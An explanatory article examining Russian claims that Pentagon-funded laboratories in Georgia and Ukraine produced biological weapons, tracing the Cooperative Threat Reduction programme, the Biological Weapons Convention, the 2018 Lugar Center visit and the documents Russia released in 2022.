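# Russian claims that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia made biological weapons

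## The laboratories, the programme that paid for them and the treaty

For more than fifteen years Russian officials and state media have accused the United States of making biological weapons in Pentagon-supported laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia took the accusation to the UN Security Council and to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975. The laboratories exist, the Pentagon did fund them and they held dangerous pathogens, but no public evidence shows that they worked on weapons.

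Much of the confusion comes from the word "biolab", which can mean a bioweapons plant or any laboratory that handles microbes, including one that tests a farmer's dead pigs for swine fever. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, used the word in the headline of a June 2026 news report, *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. The US Director of National Intelligence had released what her office called evidence of American funding for more than 120 biolabs. Nothing in that statement is about weapons, but someone who has heard the Russian claims for years may well read it as an admission that they are true.

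### Why the Pentagon paid for laboratories in former Soviet states

The Soviet Union joined the BWC but violated it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* (June 2022) describes a Soviet weapons complex of dozens of research, development and production sites, whose tens of thousands of employees made weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the sites, cultures and staff were scattered across several new countries. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes the worry at the time that highly trained staff who were losing their income and status might sell what they knew to other governments.

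Congress responded in 1991 with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme (CTR), often called Nunn-Lugar after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Russia was one of the recipients. George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed an umbrella agreement in June 1992, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and almost all the work on missiles and nuclear warheads took place on Russian soil. Thousands of former Russian bioweapons scientists moved to civilian research projects with their government's approval. Until 2014 Russia also sat on the governing board of the International Science and Technology Center, which it had set up with the United States, the EU and Japan to employ such scientists. The Pentagon says that Russia, as a board member, repeatedly approved the projects in Georgia and other countries that it now criticises. Those approvals count against the accusation,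 though they prove nothing about work done after Russia left.

The history and other work of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which runs CTR, have not helped to calm suspicion. Its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) traces the agency's roots to the Manhattan Project. Besides CTR, DTRA supports the American nuclear deterrent and studies how to strike deeply buried targets, so a health ministry that accepts laboratory equipment from it can expect questions.

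Congress widened CTR in 1997 and, from fiscal 2004, allowed it to work outside the former Soviet Union in exceptional cases, according to a Defense Threat Reduction Agency history of the programme. CTR's biological part, the Biological Threat Reduction Program (BTRP), paid for the disputed laboratories. It began by dismantling Soviet weapons sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* says it then moved on to securing or destroying pathogen collections and helping partner countries detect, diagnose and report outbreaks.

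Securing dangerous microbes is hard to separate from diagnosing the diseases they cause. A laboratory needs a known strain for comparison to confirm a case of anthrax, so a country cannot make its collections safe simply by destroying every sample. Microbes such as those that cause anthrax and plague are classed as especially dangerous pathogens, so laboratories need special permits and containment to keep them.

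### Who runs the laboratories, and what they do

Ukraine's government owns and operates the Ukrainian sites. *The Department of Defense's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, a U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet of 11 March 2022, lists the department's partners in Ukraine as the health ministry, the state veterinary service and the agrarian academy. Georgia's national disease control centre owns the Lugar Center, the Tbilisi laboratory that drew the first accusations.

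The Ukrainian defence ministry's role in the programme is disputed. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency says in an undated fact sheet, *Ukraine Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, that the ministry received three mobile diagnostic laboratories for disease surveillance in the armed forces. Russia says that the ministry's laboratories in four cities were the real recipients of the money.

In a typical project, BTRP pays for better security around a pathogen collection, supplies diagnostic equipment and trains the staff. Ukrainian scientists then use the laboratory to track a disease that matters locally, such as African swine fever or COVID-19. Some projects include field research. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) describes two that collected data on avian diseases in migratory birds, as part of an international effort to understand how bird flu spreads. DTRA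 says it sponsors no gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as the ability to spread.

Most of this description comes from the accused governments, whose word alone would settle little, but some of it can be checked elsewhere. Zanders points out that public websites, including the US embassy in Kyiv's, had for years carried detailed project descriptions that listed funding and partners, and that the funded researchers published scientific papers.

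### The 2005 agreement

The programme's legal basis in Ukraine is a short agreement that the Pentagon and the Ukrainian health ministry signed in Kyiv on 29 August 2005. The U.S. Department of State published the text in its treaty series as *Agreement Between the United States of America and Ukraine* (2005). Under Article I, the agreement's purpose is to prevent the spread of technology, pathogens and expertise that could serve a weapons programme. Ukraine must use the aid only for that purpose. Article I also names three institutes, in Lviv, Odesa and Kyiv, and lets the ministry add others.

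Article III provides up to $15 million for joint biological research, detection of and response to "biological threat agents", and better protection and record-keeping for dangerous pathogens. Article IV requires Ukraine to gather all its dangerous pathogens in secure central laboratories that receive American aid. Ukraine must also share data from its disease surveillance and give the Pentagon "requested copies" of dangerous strains for joint research in Ukrainian and American laboratories. That research must serve "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", a phrase from the BWC. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported the pathogen-sharing plan at the time.

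Under Article VII, either side may treat information as sensitive but must clearly mark it as such, and the other side then protects it from disclosure.

Russia described these terms to the BWC's members in *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (September 2022). It correctly wrote that the agreement concentrates the pathogens in US-assisted laboratories and that Article V gives Pentagon representatives the right to take part in all aspects of the work. But it misstated two other terms, writing that Ukraine must send copies of *all* strains and that information becomes sensitive "by default". Under the agreement, Ukraine must send only "requested copies", and information is sensitive only if it is marked.

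Russia has exaggerated more than it has invented, however. The agreement puts no limit on how many strains the Pentagon may request or how much it may mark as sensitive, and it leaves the details of strain-sharing to annual plans and side arrangements. These terms give some grounds for suspicion, but they don't point to a weapon.

### Sites, spending and the programme today

The Pentagon said in a fact sheet of 11 March 2022 that it had spent approximately $200 million in Ukraine since 2005, or around $12 million a year, supporting 46 sites. These were "laboratories, health facilities, and diagnostic sites", so not all 46 were research laboratories, let alone high-containment ones. The June 2022 fact sheet repeated the figure without naming the sites, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported it on 9 June in *US supported 46 bio facilities in Ukraine as part of peaceful programs*.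 Any claim in 2026 to have discovered 46 Ukrainian facilities would therefore repeat a figure the Pentagon published four years earlier. Russia's September 2022 paper gave a lower count of 30 laboratories in 14 communities by 2020.

BTRP's worldwide budget is also public. It rose from $203 million in fiscal 2020 to $225 million in fiscal 2021, according to Roll Call's *Congress rejects Biden's proposed cut to biosafety program* (2022). Donald Trump had requested $127 million for 2021 and Joe Biden requested $124 million for the following year, but Congress rejected both cuts. Presidents do not usually negotiate funding for a secret weapons programme in public, although a public budget cannot rule out a hidden programme.

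The programme still exists. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) and Ukraine's health ministry renewed their agreement in Warsaw in November 2023 (Chaney, 2023, *DTRA and Ministry of Health of Ukraine Strengthen Commitment to Transparency*). DTRA wrote in its 2025 financial report that it was reshaping Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) to fit the Trump administration's review of foreign assistance and to make allies pay more of the cost.

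Congress provided $282.8 million for all of CTR in fiscal 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act*, a draft of that year's defence bill, assigned $160.4 million of this to biological work. The Pentagon has requested $221.3 million for CTR in fiscal 2027, about a fifth less, in the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* (the department took that name in 2025). The book still lists BTRP as a CTR activity but gives no figures by country, so it does not show how much of the money, if any, now goes to Ukraine or Georgia.

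### A ban on purposes, without inspectors

Whether any of this work was illegal depends on the BWC, which has no list of forbidden microbes. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. The first ban depends on purpose, so an institute may lawfully keep a tube of anthrax to diagnose sick cattle but not to kill people, even though the tube looks the same in both cases.

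Article X also encourages countries to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and know-how for peaceful purposes. The United States defends its work in Ukraine as this kind of cooperation and has regularly reported on such projects to the treaty's other members.

Two articles of the treaty cover suspected breaches. Under Article V, members undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. They have since added the option of a formal consultative meeting, where all members can hear one state's doubts about another. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia used both articles in 2022. Russia and the United States can each veto a Security Council investigation.

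The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an organisation with its own. BWC members only invite one another to file annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, and in 2022, 99 of 184 members did so. No joint body analyses the reports, and outsiders can read them only if the state concerned agrees. Russia complains that the American reports leave out projects abroad. The complaint has some force as a point about transparency, although the United States describes those projects in its Article X papers.

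The treaty's first formal consultative meeting did not settle a similar dispute. Cuba obtained the meeting in 1997, after accusing the United States of dropping a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. Twelve other states submitted observations. The British chairman reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was so technical and so much time had passed.

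This arrangement favours the accuser. A government needs only a dangerous pathogen and a military donor to raise suspicion, and both are present wherever BTRP works. The accused must then prove that it had no intention of making weapons, at dozens of sites and over many years, with no neutral inspector to confirm its account. The accuser can also add new charges faster than anyone can answer the old ones, which Zanders says Russia did. Even sensible precautions can look suspicious. In the first days of the invasion, Ukrainian laboratories destroyed samples on World Health Organization advice to prevent an accidental release, and Russia called it a cover-up.

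### What a weapons programme would look like

Purpose cannot be observed directly, but a weapons programme needs things that a public health laboratory does not. The most obvious is bulk production. Diagnosis and research use small cultures, while a weapon meant to cause mass casualties requires large fermenters and storage. Such equipment suggests a weapons programme if no vaccine or other product explains it. A weapons programme also needs weaponization, the processing and testing that make an agent survive storage and spread through the air. Delivery systems, such as bombs or spray tanks filled with plague, are the clearest sign because they have no public health use.

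Secrecy is weak evidence of a weapons programme. It matters because the Soviet programme hid behind civilian institutes, but ordinary biodefence laboratories also keep secrets, and most countries restrict who may see where they store anthrax. Military funding is even weaker evidence, because Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) has been a Pentagon programme from the start. The choice of experiments can be stronger evidence, since work to make a microbe resist the available drugs or vaccines would be hard to explain as disease surveillance.

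None of these tests is perfect. A programme at an early stage might consist of a few people in one room, with no fermenters or munitions, and a visitor could easily miss it. But Russia alleges a network of some thirty laboratories at work for years, which should leave behind equipment as well as documents. Russia has also had an unusual chance to look for them. Since 2014, according to the Pentagon, it has held two laboratories that BTRP upgraded, and its troops took several more Ukrainian biological research sites in 2022.

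## Georgia: the accusations against the Lugar Center and the visit by foreign experts

Moscow accused the US Army of making diseases long before the Lugar Center existed. In the 1980s the KGB spread a story that the army had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, its research base in Maryland. Such stories faded as the Soviet Union collapsed. Milton Leitenberg, in *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021*, dates their return to March 1998, when General Valentin Yevstigneev told a Russian newspaper that a foreign military laboratory had created AIDS. Yevstigneev had run the Soviet defence ministry's bioweapons directorate until 1992. In 1999 he suggested that foreigners had also introduced Colorado beetles to Russia, repeating a charge from East German and Polish propaganda of the 1950s.

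In 2007 Nikolai Patrushev, then head of the FSB security service, reportedly told Vladimir Putin that Western medical centres were developing genetic weapons against Russians. But a few months later the general in charge of Russia's biological defence troops said there was no official evidence that any country was developing biological weapons.

Zanders thinks the campaign over Georgia probably began early in 2008, the year Russia invaded the country. In Leitenberg's chronology, the first article alleging secret weapons work there appeared in *Pravda* in December 2009. He counts hundreds after it, with peaks in 2013 and 2018. Gennady Onishchenko, Russia's chief sanitary inspector, led the 2013 accusations. He had already accused Georgia of bringing African swine fever into southern Russia as "economic subversion", and he now called the Lugar Center an American naval laboratory that violated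 the BWC. He also said openly that Georgian products' access to the Russian market was linked to the American military presence.

### Did Russian officials know the claims were false?

Leitenberg considers all these allegations false. He also writes that "there can be little question" that the Russian government knows this, which is a separate conclusion and harder to prove.

Leitenberg's best evidence is that Russians had access to the laboratory. In 2013 the head of Georgia's disease control centre, Amiran Gamkrelidze, invited Onishchenko to send experts, but according to Leitenberg nobody replied. About 18 people from Russia still visited between 2016 and mid-2019, at least half of them government scientists, according to Gamkrelidze's deputy, Paata Imnadze. Leitenberg argues that when a Russian general said in 2018 that the US military occupied two of the building's five floors, the Russian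 government must already have known from these visitors that the claim was false.

That is a good argument about the floors, but it doesn't apply to every claim. Two of the visitors came for World Health Organization training, three came to install equipment and the rest made introductory visits. Leitenberg assumes that they reported to the defence ministry but doesn't document it. Men who had helped hide a Soviet weapons programme behind civilian institutes may also have sincerely suspected the Americans of doing the same. Still, they were careless with facts. Yevstigneev said in August 2013 that a former American intelligence chief ran the Lugar Center, then within weeks said it was a former Georgian intelligence chief.

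### What the laboratory does

The United States built the Lugar Center near Tbilisi's airport and opened it in March 2011. According to Leitenberg, the United States spent $350 million on the center and smaller laboratories elsewhere in Georgia. The two countries ran the center jointly until 2013, when Georgia's disease control center took it over. Georgia has paid for the whole network since 2018.

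*Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) is the fullest outside description of the center. Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, toured the site with other foreign experts in November 2018. The center diagnoses outbreaks, keeps the national collection of bacteria and viruses, and has a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest containment level, for microbes that can kill people. In 2017 its work on especially dangerous pathogens included testing 1,030 soil samples, 1,365 rodent samples, 878 samples of ticks, fleas and similar parasites, and 145 samples from patients. Only 18 of the samples yielded confirmed cultures of such a pathogen. Most of the collection is older than the center's building. Soviet scientists left it in an institute in central Tbilisi, which was a much less suitable place to store it.

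The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, a US Army medical institute, was a tenant at the center, where nine American military personnel worked. Their projects covered unexplained fevers, antibiotic resistance, stomach infections among Americans in Georgia, sexually transmitted infections among Georgian personnel, and the distribution of mosquitoes, sand flies and ticks. Staff told the visitors that none of the work was classified.

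So the accusations drew on real facts: Pentagon money, American soldiers in the building, a freezer of dangerous microbes and a survey of biting insects. In January 2018 the Bulgarian journalist Dilyana Gaytandzhieva used such facts in a 49-page online article, *The Pentagon Bio-Weapons*. It presented authentic records of the American biological weapons programme, which ended in 1969, alongside the Lugar Center's current research on some of the same pathogens, such as those that cause anthrax and tularemia. It implied that this research continued the weapons programme. Leitenberg first writes that Russian intelligence "unquestionably" prepared the article, but later calls this only the most likely assumption.

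### Giorgadze's files and the 73 deaths

The most serious charge came from Igor Giorgadze, a KGB veteran and former Georgian security minister. He had lived in Moscow since 1995, when Georgia accused him of involvement in an attempt to kill its president. At a news conference there on 11 September 2018, he asked Donald Trump to investigate experiments on people at the center (TASS's *Former Georgian ministers urges Trump to investigate experiments at Lugar laboratory*). According to Myth Detector, a Georgian fact-checking site partly funded by the US government, he said only that it was "quite possible" that American army biologists and contractors had run secret and often fatal experiments.

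Giorgadze released two sets of papers. The first set listed deaths among hepatitis C patients who had taken sofosbuvir, an antiviral drug that the American company Gilead Sciences sells as Sovaldi. Leitenberg counts thirty deaths in these papers and notes that they did not record how ill the patients had been. The second set consisted of American patents, including one for a device to release toxic mosquitoes. The patents are genuine, but they all belong to one private inventor in Virginia, and an inventor can patent a device without showing that it works. Giorgadze said he could not tell what part the center had played in the patents, and he did not rule out that his documents were elaborate fakes.

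General Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, went much further at a Moscow briefing on 4 October, saying that 73 people had died, 24 in December 2015 and 49 later, according to the German broadcaster DW. Kirillov argued that such "almost simultaneous" deaths implied that the center had tested a highly toxic chemical or a lethal biological agent under cover of medical treatment. Nurlan Aliyev, an analyst of the region, points out that the briefing coincided with British and Dutch accusations that Russian spies had tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The timing suggests a motive for the briefing but is not evidence of how the patients died.

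Georgia was running a national campaign to eliminate hepatitis C at the time. Leitenberg cites 36,012 patients treated at 32 institutions, with a cure rate of 98 percent. If Kirillov's figure is right, about one patient in 500 died. This is only a rough rate because the deaths Kirillov cites occurred in 2015 and 2016, while the patient total extends beyond those years, so the rate in those two years would have been higher. But many of the patients were very sick. According to the Georgian news site Agenda.ge, Giorgadze himself spoke of patients in the advanced stages of the disease. Many such patients have cirrhosis or liver cancer and may die even if the drug clears the virus.

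Kirillov argued that Sovaldi had caused no deaths in Russia, so the Georgian patients must have received something else. Some of the rebuttals missed this point. Myth Detector answered that Russia's own health ministry had registered Sovaldi in 2016, which rebuts any suggestion that the drug itself is a poison but doesn't address whether the patients received it. To support his claim, Kirillov needed autopsies, toxicology results or evidence that equally ill patients elsewhere died less often. The files he relied on contain none of these, and no explanation of why anyone would test a secret weapon on patients in a national treatment campaign, where doctors at dozens of institutions were keeping records.

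Gamkrelidze called the allegations "unimaginable falsehoods and slander". The Pentagon told DW that they were an invention of a Russian disinformation campaign, and a spokesman told the Russian agency Sputnik that the center belonged to Georgia and developed no weapons. Leitenberg complains, fairly, that the Americans missed a chance to rebut Kirillov's claims line by line.

Putin also repeated the allegation, adding a claim about drugs that could affect people according to their ethnicity. But Myth Detector's *Putin calls as dangerous for Georgians the medication* quotes him as saying that he could not judge how trustworthy the documents were. When the BBC asked Giorgadze about the patents that November, he denied having linked them to the center. Kirillov told the same BBC crew that the documents "prove" the case.

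### Two days in November

In July 2018, before Giorgadze's news conference, Georgia invited every BWC member to visit the laboratory, and 17 accepted. *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018), Georgia and Germany's working paper on the visit, lists them as Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the United States, Colombia, Chile, Uganda, Mali, Cameroon, Kazakhstan, Iraq, Myanmar and Malaysia. The 17 states sent 19 experts and diplomats. The EU's diplomatic service, the treaty's support unit and King's College London each sent an observer, and Germany paid travel costs for those who asked.

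Russia declined. In a memo to other members on 10 October, it wrote that Georgia wanted "to create an illusion of legitimacy and transparency" and that Russia saw no value in "such a politically biased event". Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova told the BBC that Russia wanted an inspection and had no interest in a "museum excursion".

The visitors spent 14 and 15 November on the site, always with escorts. They toured all the lower-containment laboratories, the Walter Reed unit's rooms, the stores, the incinerator, the roof and the administrative building. Four experts with experience of high-containment work spent three hours in the level 3 laboratory. The team questioned scientists, guards and maintenance staff, and asked for documents such as safety committee minutes and sample registration forms. They could not bring cameras, but they could ask the hosts to take photographs.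 Staff were allowed to refuse access for reasons such as national security or unpublished research, but Lentzos writes that the team was confident it had seen the whole site.

A Malaysian defence ministry official, Kathryn Tham Bee Lin, led the team and drafted its report, which the visitors finished without their hosts present. The visitors found that the size of the laboratories, the number of staff and the types of pathogens matched what Georgia had declared. All the equipment they saw suited the stated purposes. The team "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes".

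Large features such as industrial fermenters, chambers for testing aerosols on animals or two closed American floors would be hard to hide from 22 people with access to every part of the building. The animal facility was not in use for animal work. Some space that the Americans had planned for high-containment work had never passed certification, and the center was using it for lower-risk work. Lentzos's room-by-room account includes no patient wards, so it is hard to see how people could have died in a drug trial inside the building.

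The invitation went out almost four months before the visit, which was long enough to move a few vials or files. The visitors took no samples for analysis, and they could not see what had happened in 2015. Their report does not mention the hepatitis patients. Investigating those deaths would have required examining medical records at the hospitals that treated them. The visit did not cover any other Georgian laboratory. Georgia and Germany acknowledge that such visits are "no substitute for verification", and Lentzos writes that the team's task was to gain confidence in Georgia's compliance, not to rule on it.

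Russia's charge of political bias has some merit. Reporters filmed the visitors getting off their bus, and Georgia's deputy foreign minister called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda". On the first day, the health minister told reporters what the visit would demonstrate, according to the Georgian news site Civil.ge. However, Russia could have sent its own specialists and recorded a dissent, since the rules required the report to include divergent views. Lentzos recalls no real disagreement in the team, although the wording took nearly three hours because everyone knew how governments would use it.

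The visit was discussed again in Geneva on 4 December, at a public side event during the BWC's annual meeting, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Sweden commented. Lentzos lists the points raised without saying who made which. One was that these visits lack a robust method, which leaves room for politically motivated conclusions. Others concerned whether visitors should take samples, what expertise a team needs and whether annual declarations should give more detail on sensitive work. These are reasonable criticisms of the whole format, which France first tried in 2013. Espona (2024), in *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, lists six such exercises, hosted by Georgia, France, the Benelux countries, Germany, Morocco and Kyrgyzstan.

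### From hepatitis to COVID-19

The accusations continued after the visit. In January 2019 a Georgian opposition politician blamed the center for an outbreak of H1N1 swine flu, a virus that had been spreading around the world since 2009, two years before the center opened. A survey that April asked Georgians whether the center had contributed to the spread of epidemics; 38 percent thought it had not, 21 percent thought it had and 40 percent did not know.

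COVID-19 gave the story a much larger audience. On 20 January 2020 a website of the Russian defence ministry quoted Igor Nikulin, a supposed weapons expert, as suggesting that the new pneumonia in China might be a biological weapon. Russian media presented Nikulin as a former United Nations adviser, but UN agencies could find no link to him. Four days later he told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Giorgadze's papers showed the Lugar Center had created a drone carrying malarial mosquitoes. Giorgadze had cited a patent for such a drone 16 months earlier, but it belonged to someone else and he could not connect it to the laboratory.

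By July 2021 EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks pro-Kremlin media, had recorded 860 false stories about the pandemic. In an early batch, most stories did not call the virus a weapon, and some denied that it existed. Russia's health minister, Mikhail Murashko, said on state television that he saw no reason to doubt the virus's natural origin.

Hackers also targeted the center. In 2018 Gaytandzhieva published stolen emails between Georgian health officials and Americans about the US military scientists working there. In September 2020 Georgia's health ministry announced that foreign intelligence agents had broken into its computers and that medical documents about the center had appeared on foreign websites. Myth Detector reported that Imnadze had suggested the attack might have come from Russia.

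## Ukraine: what the documents offered as proof show

General Kirillov, who had presented the Georgian hepatitis files, turned to Ukraine before the full-scale war began. In January 2022 he gave an interview for *The Andromeda Strain*, a Russian documentary about American-supported laboratories in former Soviet countries. The film suggested that the laboratories could make weapons for use during a NATO invasion of Russia, according to *Russian State-Sponsored Amplification of Bio Lab Disinformation Amid War in Ukraine* (2022), a study by Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats. So the accusation was made before Russian troops captured the papers that were supposed to prove it.

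### Russia's case at its strongest

The Russian Defence Ministry began publishing Ukrainian documents on 6 March 2022. The biologists who later rejected its conclusions treated the documents as genuine, and some of the facts in them look bad at first sight. Laboratories that had received Pentagon money kept microbes that make people ill. On the second day of the invasion, Ukraine's health minister ordered two laboratories to destroy their cultures, before any outsider could examine them. Other documents described studies of viruses in animals that cross the Russian border, and a shipment of human blood abroad. Then a senior American official told the Senate she was worried that Russian forces would capture research materials, which seems odd if the materials were harmless.

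American denials also did little to convince people who remembered Iraq. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, reminded the Security Council of "that famous test tube" that Colin Powell had held up there in 2003 while presenting false intelligence about Iraqi weapons.

The American news site The Intercept (2022) examined the main papers and what Kirillov and the ministry's spokesman, Igor Konashenkov, said about them.

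| Paper | Subject | Russian officials' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to laboratories in Kharkiv and Poltava | Destruction of listed bacteria | Ukraine was hiding a military programme |
| Bird projects | Bird flu in ducks that migrate to Russia | The Pentagon wanted a covert way to spread disease |
| Proposal R-781 | Infections in Ukrainian and Georgian bats | Bats could carry weapons agents |
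| Tick and rodent projects | Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and hantavirus | Ukraine planned to send infected animals to Russia |
| Record of a blood shipment | Samples sent to Australia | The Pentagon was studying "Slavic DNA" for an ethnic weapon |

### The Kharkiv and Poltava strain lists

The destruction orders appeared first, and biologists have examined them most closely. In Recorded Future's translation, they call for the "emergency destruction of biological pathogenic agents" under existing procedures for "military emergencies". Only trained staff certified to use autoclaves, the pressurised steam vessels that sterilise laboratory waste, may do the work. The attached lists give the bacteria's Latin names. The Kharkiv laboratory destroyed 40 test tubes and the Poltava laboratory 24. TASS reported that the two collections included the causes of diphtheria, salmonellosis and dysentery.

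Konashenkov said the purpose was to "conceal any traces" of a Pentagon-financed programme. The next day, Kirillov said the only explanation for the haste was that Ukraine wanted to stop Russian experts from discovering that the laboratories had used synthetic biology to make microbes more harmful. He also called the number of pathogens "excessive".

Eugene Lewitin, a geneticist trained in Moscow, read the same lists and found only strains that any public health or epidemiological laboratory would keep. According to the paperwork, some had come from Russian laboratories. More than 800 people endorsed his open letter, which became a petition from Russian biologists. Separately, nine Russian-speaking biologists in Russia, Belarus, Sweden and France copied the lists into a spreadsheet, which Olga Pettersson, a specialist in genome sequencing, published. They found no plague, anthrax or cholera,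 and said that a weapons programme would need "a much larger base of strains". Some of these people still lived in Russia or Belarus and risked punishment for contradicting the army, which makes it hard to argue that they were speaking for Washington.

Diphtheria can kill, so "not particularly dangerous" doesn't mean harmless. The lists also cannot prove the laboratories innocent, because a strain's name does not show whether someone has altered it, and nobody could check once the tubes had been autoclaved. But Kirillov claimed that genetic experiments had taken place, and the papers he displayed are inventories with disposal instructions that don't mention any experiments.

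Kirillov had a better example in Lviv, where he said a laboratory had worked with plague, anthrax and brucellosis. The biologists' review of the Kharkiv and Poltava lists does not cover that laboratory. However, the 2005 agreement with the Pentagon names an institute in Lviv, and the agreement was meant to secure microbes that cause such diseases.

Destroying cultures is an ordinary safety precaution in a war. A shell can break open a freezer, a long power cut can thaw it, and soldiers looking for shelter may handle the tubes without knowing what they contain. Russian forces later shelled Kharkiv. The laboratory loses little by sterilising common reference strains, because it can replace them later. The World Health Organization also advised Ukraine to destroy cultures. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) dates that advice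 to March 2022, so it may have come after the minister's order, but the order relied on procedures that already existed. The order also itemises every strain, which would be odd if its purpose were to hide them.

The other supposed sign of a cover-up was a set of missing web pages. On 26 February 2022 Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, the Bulgarian journalist who had written about the Lugar Center, announced that the US embassy in Kyiv had "just deleted" its files on 11 laboratories. Recorded Future found that web archives had last captured the files in mid-2021. By 10 March the files were online again in a new directory. The most likely explanation is that the links had broken before the invasion and nobody noticed until people started looking.

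### Birds, bats and ethnic weapons

Konashenkov said on 10 March that the Pentagon's studies aimed to create "a mechanism for the covert spread of deadly pathogens". The bird papers describe monitoring avian flu in wild ducks, some of which fly on from Ukraine to Russia. As fact-checkers at Poynter (2022) pointed out, Konashenkov did not explain why research on a virus that crosses borders must be weapons work rather than an effort to protect people or poultry.

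Knowledge of migration routes could help an attacker too, so the research topic alone doesn't show whether the purpose was hostile. But to use birds as a weapon, someone would also have to infect them, test how long they stay well enough to fly and keep shedding virus, and find a way to make them land in Russia. The ministry's papers contain no such experiments. Konashenkov said that work planned for later in 2022 would test whether animals could covertly transmit African swine fever and anthrax, but The Intercept found nothing in the documents to support him. Infected ducks would also probably reach Ukrainian farms before Russian ones.

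The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told The Intercept that the bat project, R-781, got no funding and never began. The proposal was for a CDC expert to work with a veterinary specialist in Kharkiv and a researcher in Tbilisi, testing bats for bacteria and viruses, including coronaviruses, and sequencing genomes. Other papers concerned help from the Bernhard Nocht Institute in Hamburg with diagnosing diseases such as dengue. The institute denied any connection with weapons.

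Kirillov speculated, based on a document about blood samples sent to Australia, that the Pentagon wanted a weapon that would infect only ethnic Russians. Lewitin called the idea of a special Slavic DNA nonsense that echoed Nazi propaganda, and Pettersson's group said such a bacterium was "absolutely evolutionarily impossible". Russians and Ukrainians have intermarried for centuries, so an agent that targeted genes common among Russians would target Ukrainians too. Kirillov continued to make such claims. VOA's *Moscow Tones Up False Claims About ‘U.S. Bioweapon Labs’ Along Ukraine-Russia Borders* quotes him as saying that the United States sought agents "capable of targeting various ethnic groups".

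He later said that the Americans had made weapons components in Kherson, Donetsk and Luhansk. Russian troops had occupied all or part of these regions, so his own specialists could look for equipment there. VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, says Russian scientists had visited the facilities before 2022 and reported no problems, but it gives no names or dates. After a bomb killed Kirillov in Moscow in December 2024, Telegram channels suggested that his investigations were the motive. According to DFRLab's *Ukrainian biolabs* (2025), the ministry has also said that it found an especially deadly H5N1 bird flu strain, able to infect people, in an American-funded laboratory in Kherson region. Samples could be much better evidence than papers if Russia let foreign laboratories sequence them. But H5N1 has infected people since 1997, so even then, finding a strain that can do so would not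 show that anyone had engineered it.

### Nuland's testimony and the spread of the claims

The most quoted line came from Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official. On 8 March 2022 Senator Marco Rubio asked her whether Ukraine had chemical or biological weapons. She answered that it had "biological research facilities" and that Washington was working with Kyiv to keep research materials away from Russian forces. She should have begun with a plain no. According to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, she immediately added that if anyone used such weapons in Ukraine, only Russia could be behind it. Tucker Carlson told his Fox News audience that she had all but said the laboratories were working on bioweapons, and Russian diplomats shared a translation of his remarks. The story was already popular with followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a secret elite. On the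 first day of the invasion, an account called WarClandestine had suggested that Russian missiles were aimed at biolabs. The company Recorded Future thinks an American ran the account and found no sign of Russian direction. In the far-right sources it tracks, it counted fewer than 50 mentions of Ukrainian biolabs between 1 January and 23 February 2022, and more than 16,500 by 14 March. Mentions in Russian-language sources rose by over 400 percent. Some mentions may have been denials. Russian state media then quoted foreigners who promoted the story to their own audience. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian also repeated the allegations.

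Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman, said in a video on 13 March that "25 to 30 U.S.-funded biolabs in Ukraine" were researching dangerous pathogens. The Intercept called the claim about dangerous pathogens false, which was unfair because some of the laboratories did handle them. She also suggested, without evidence, that the work included gain-of-function research. Gabbard later said she had accused nobody of wrongdoing and was worried about the laboratories' security. She became Director of National Intelligence in February 2025.

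### The slides of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, after Gabbard had announced her resignation, her office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), published the press release *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). Its main claims are that the US government funded more than 120 biolabs in over 30 countries, that powerful people covered this up, that members of the Biden administration's national security team lied about it, and that some of the laboratories did dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not accuse anyone of making weapons.

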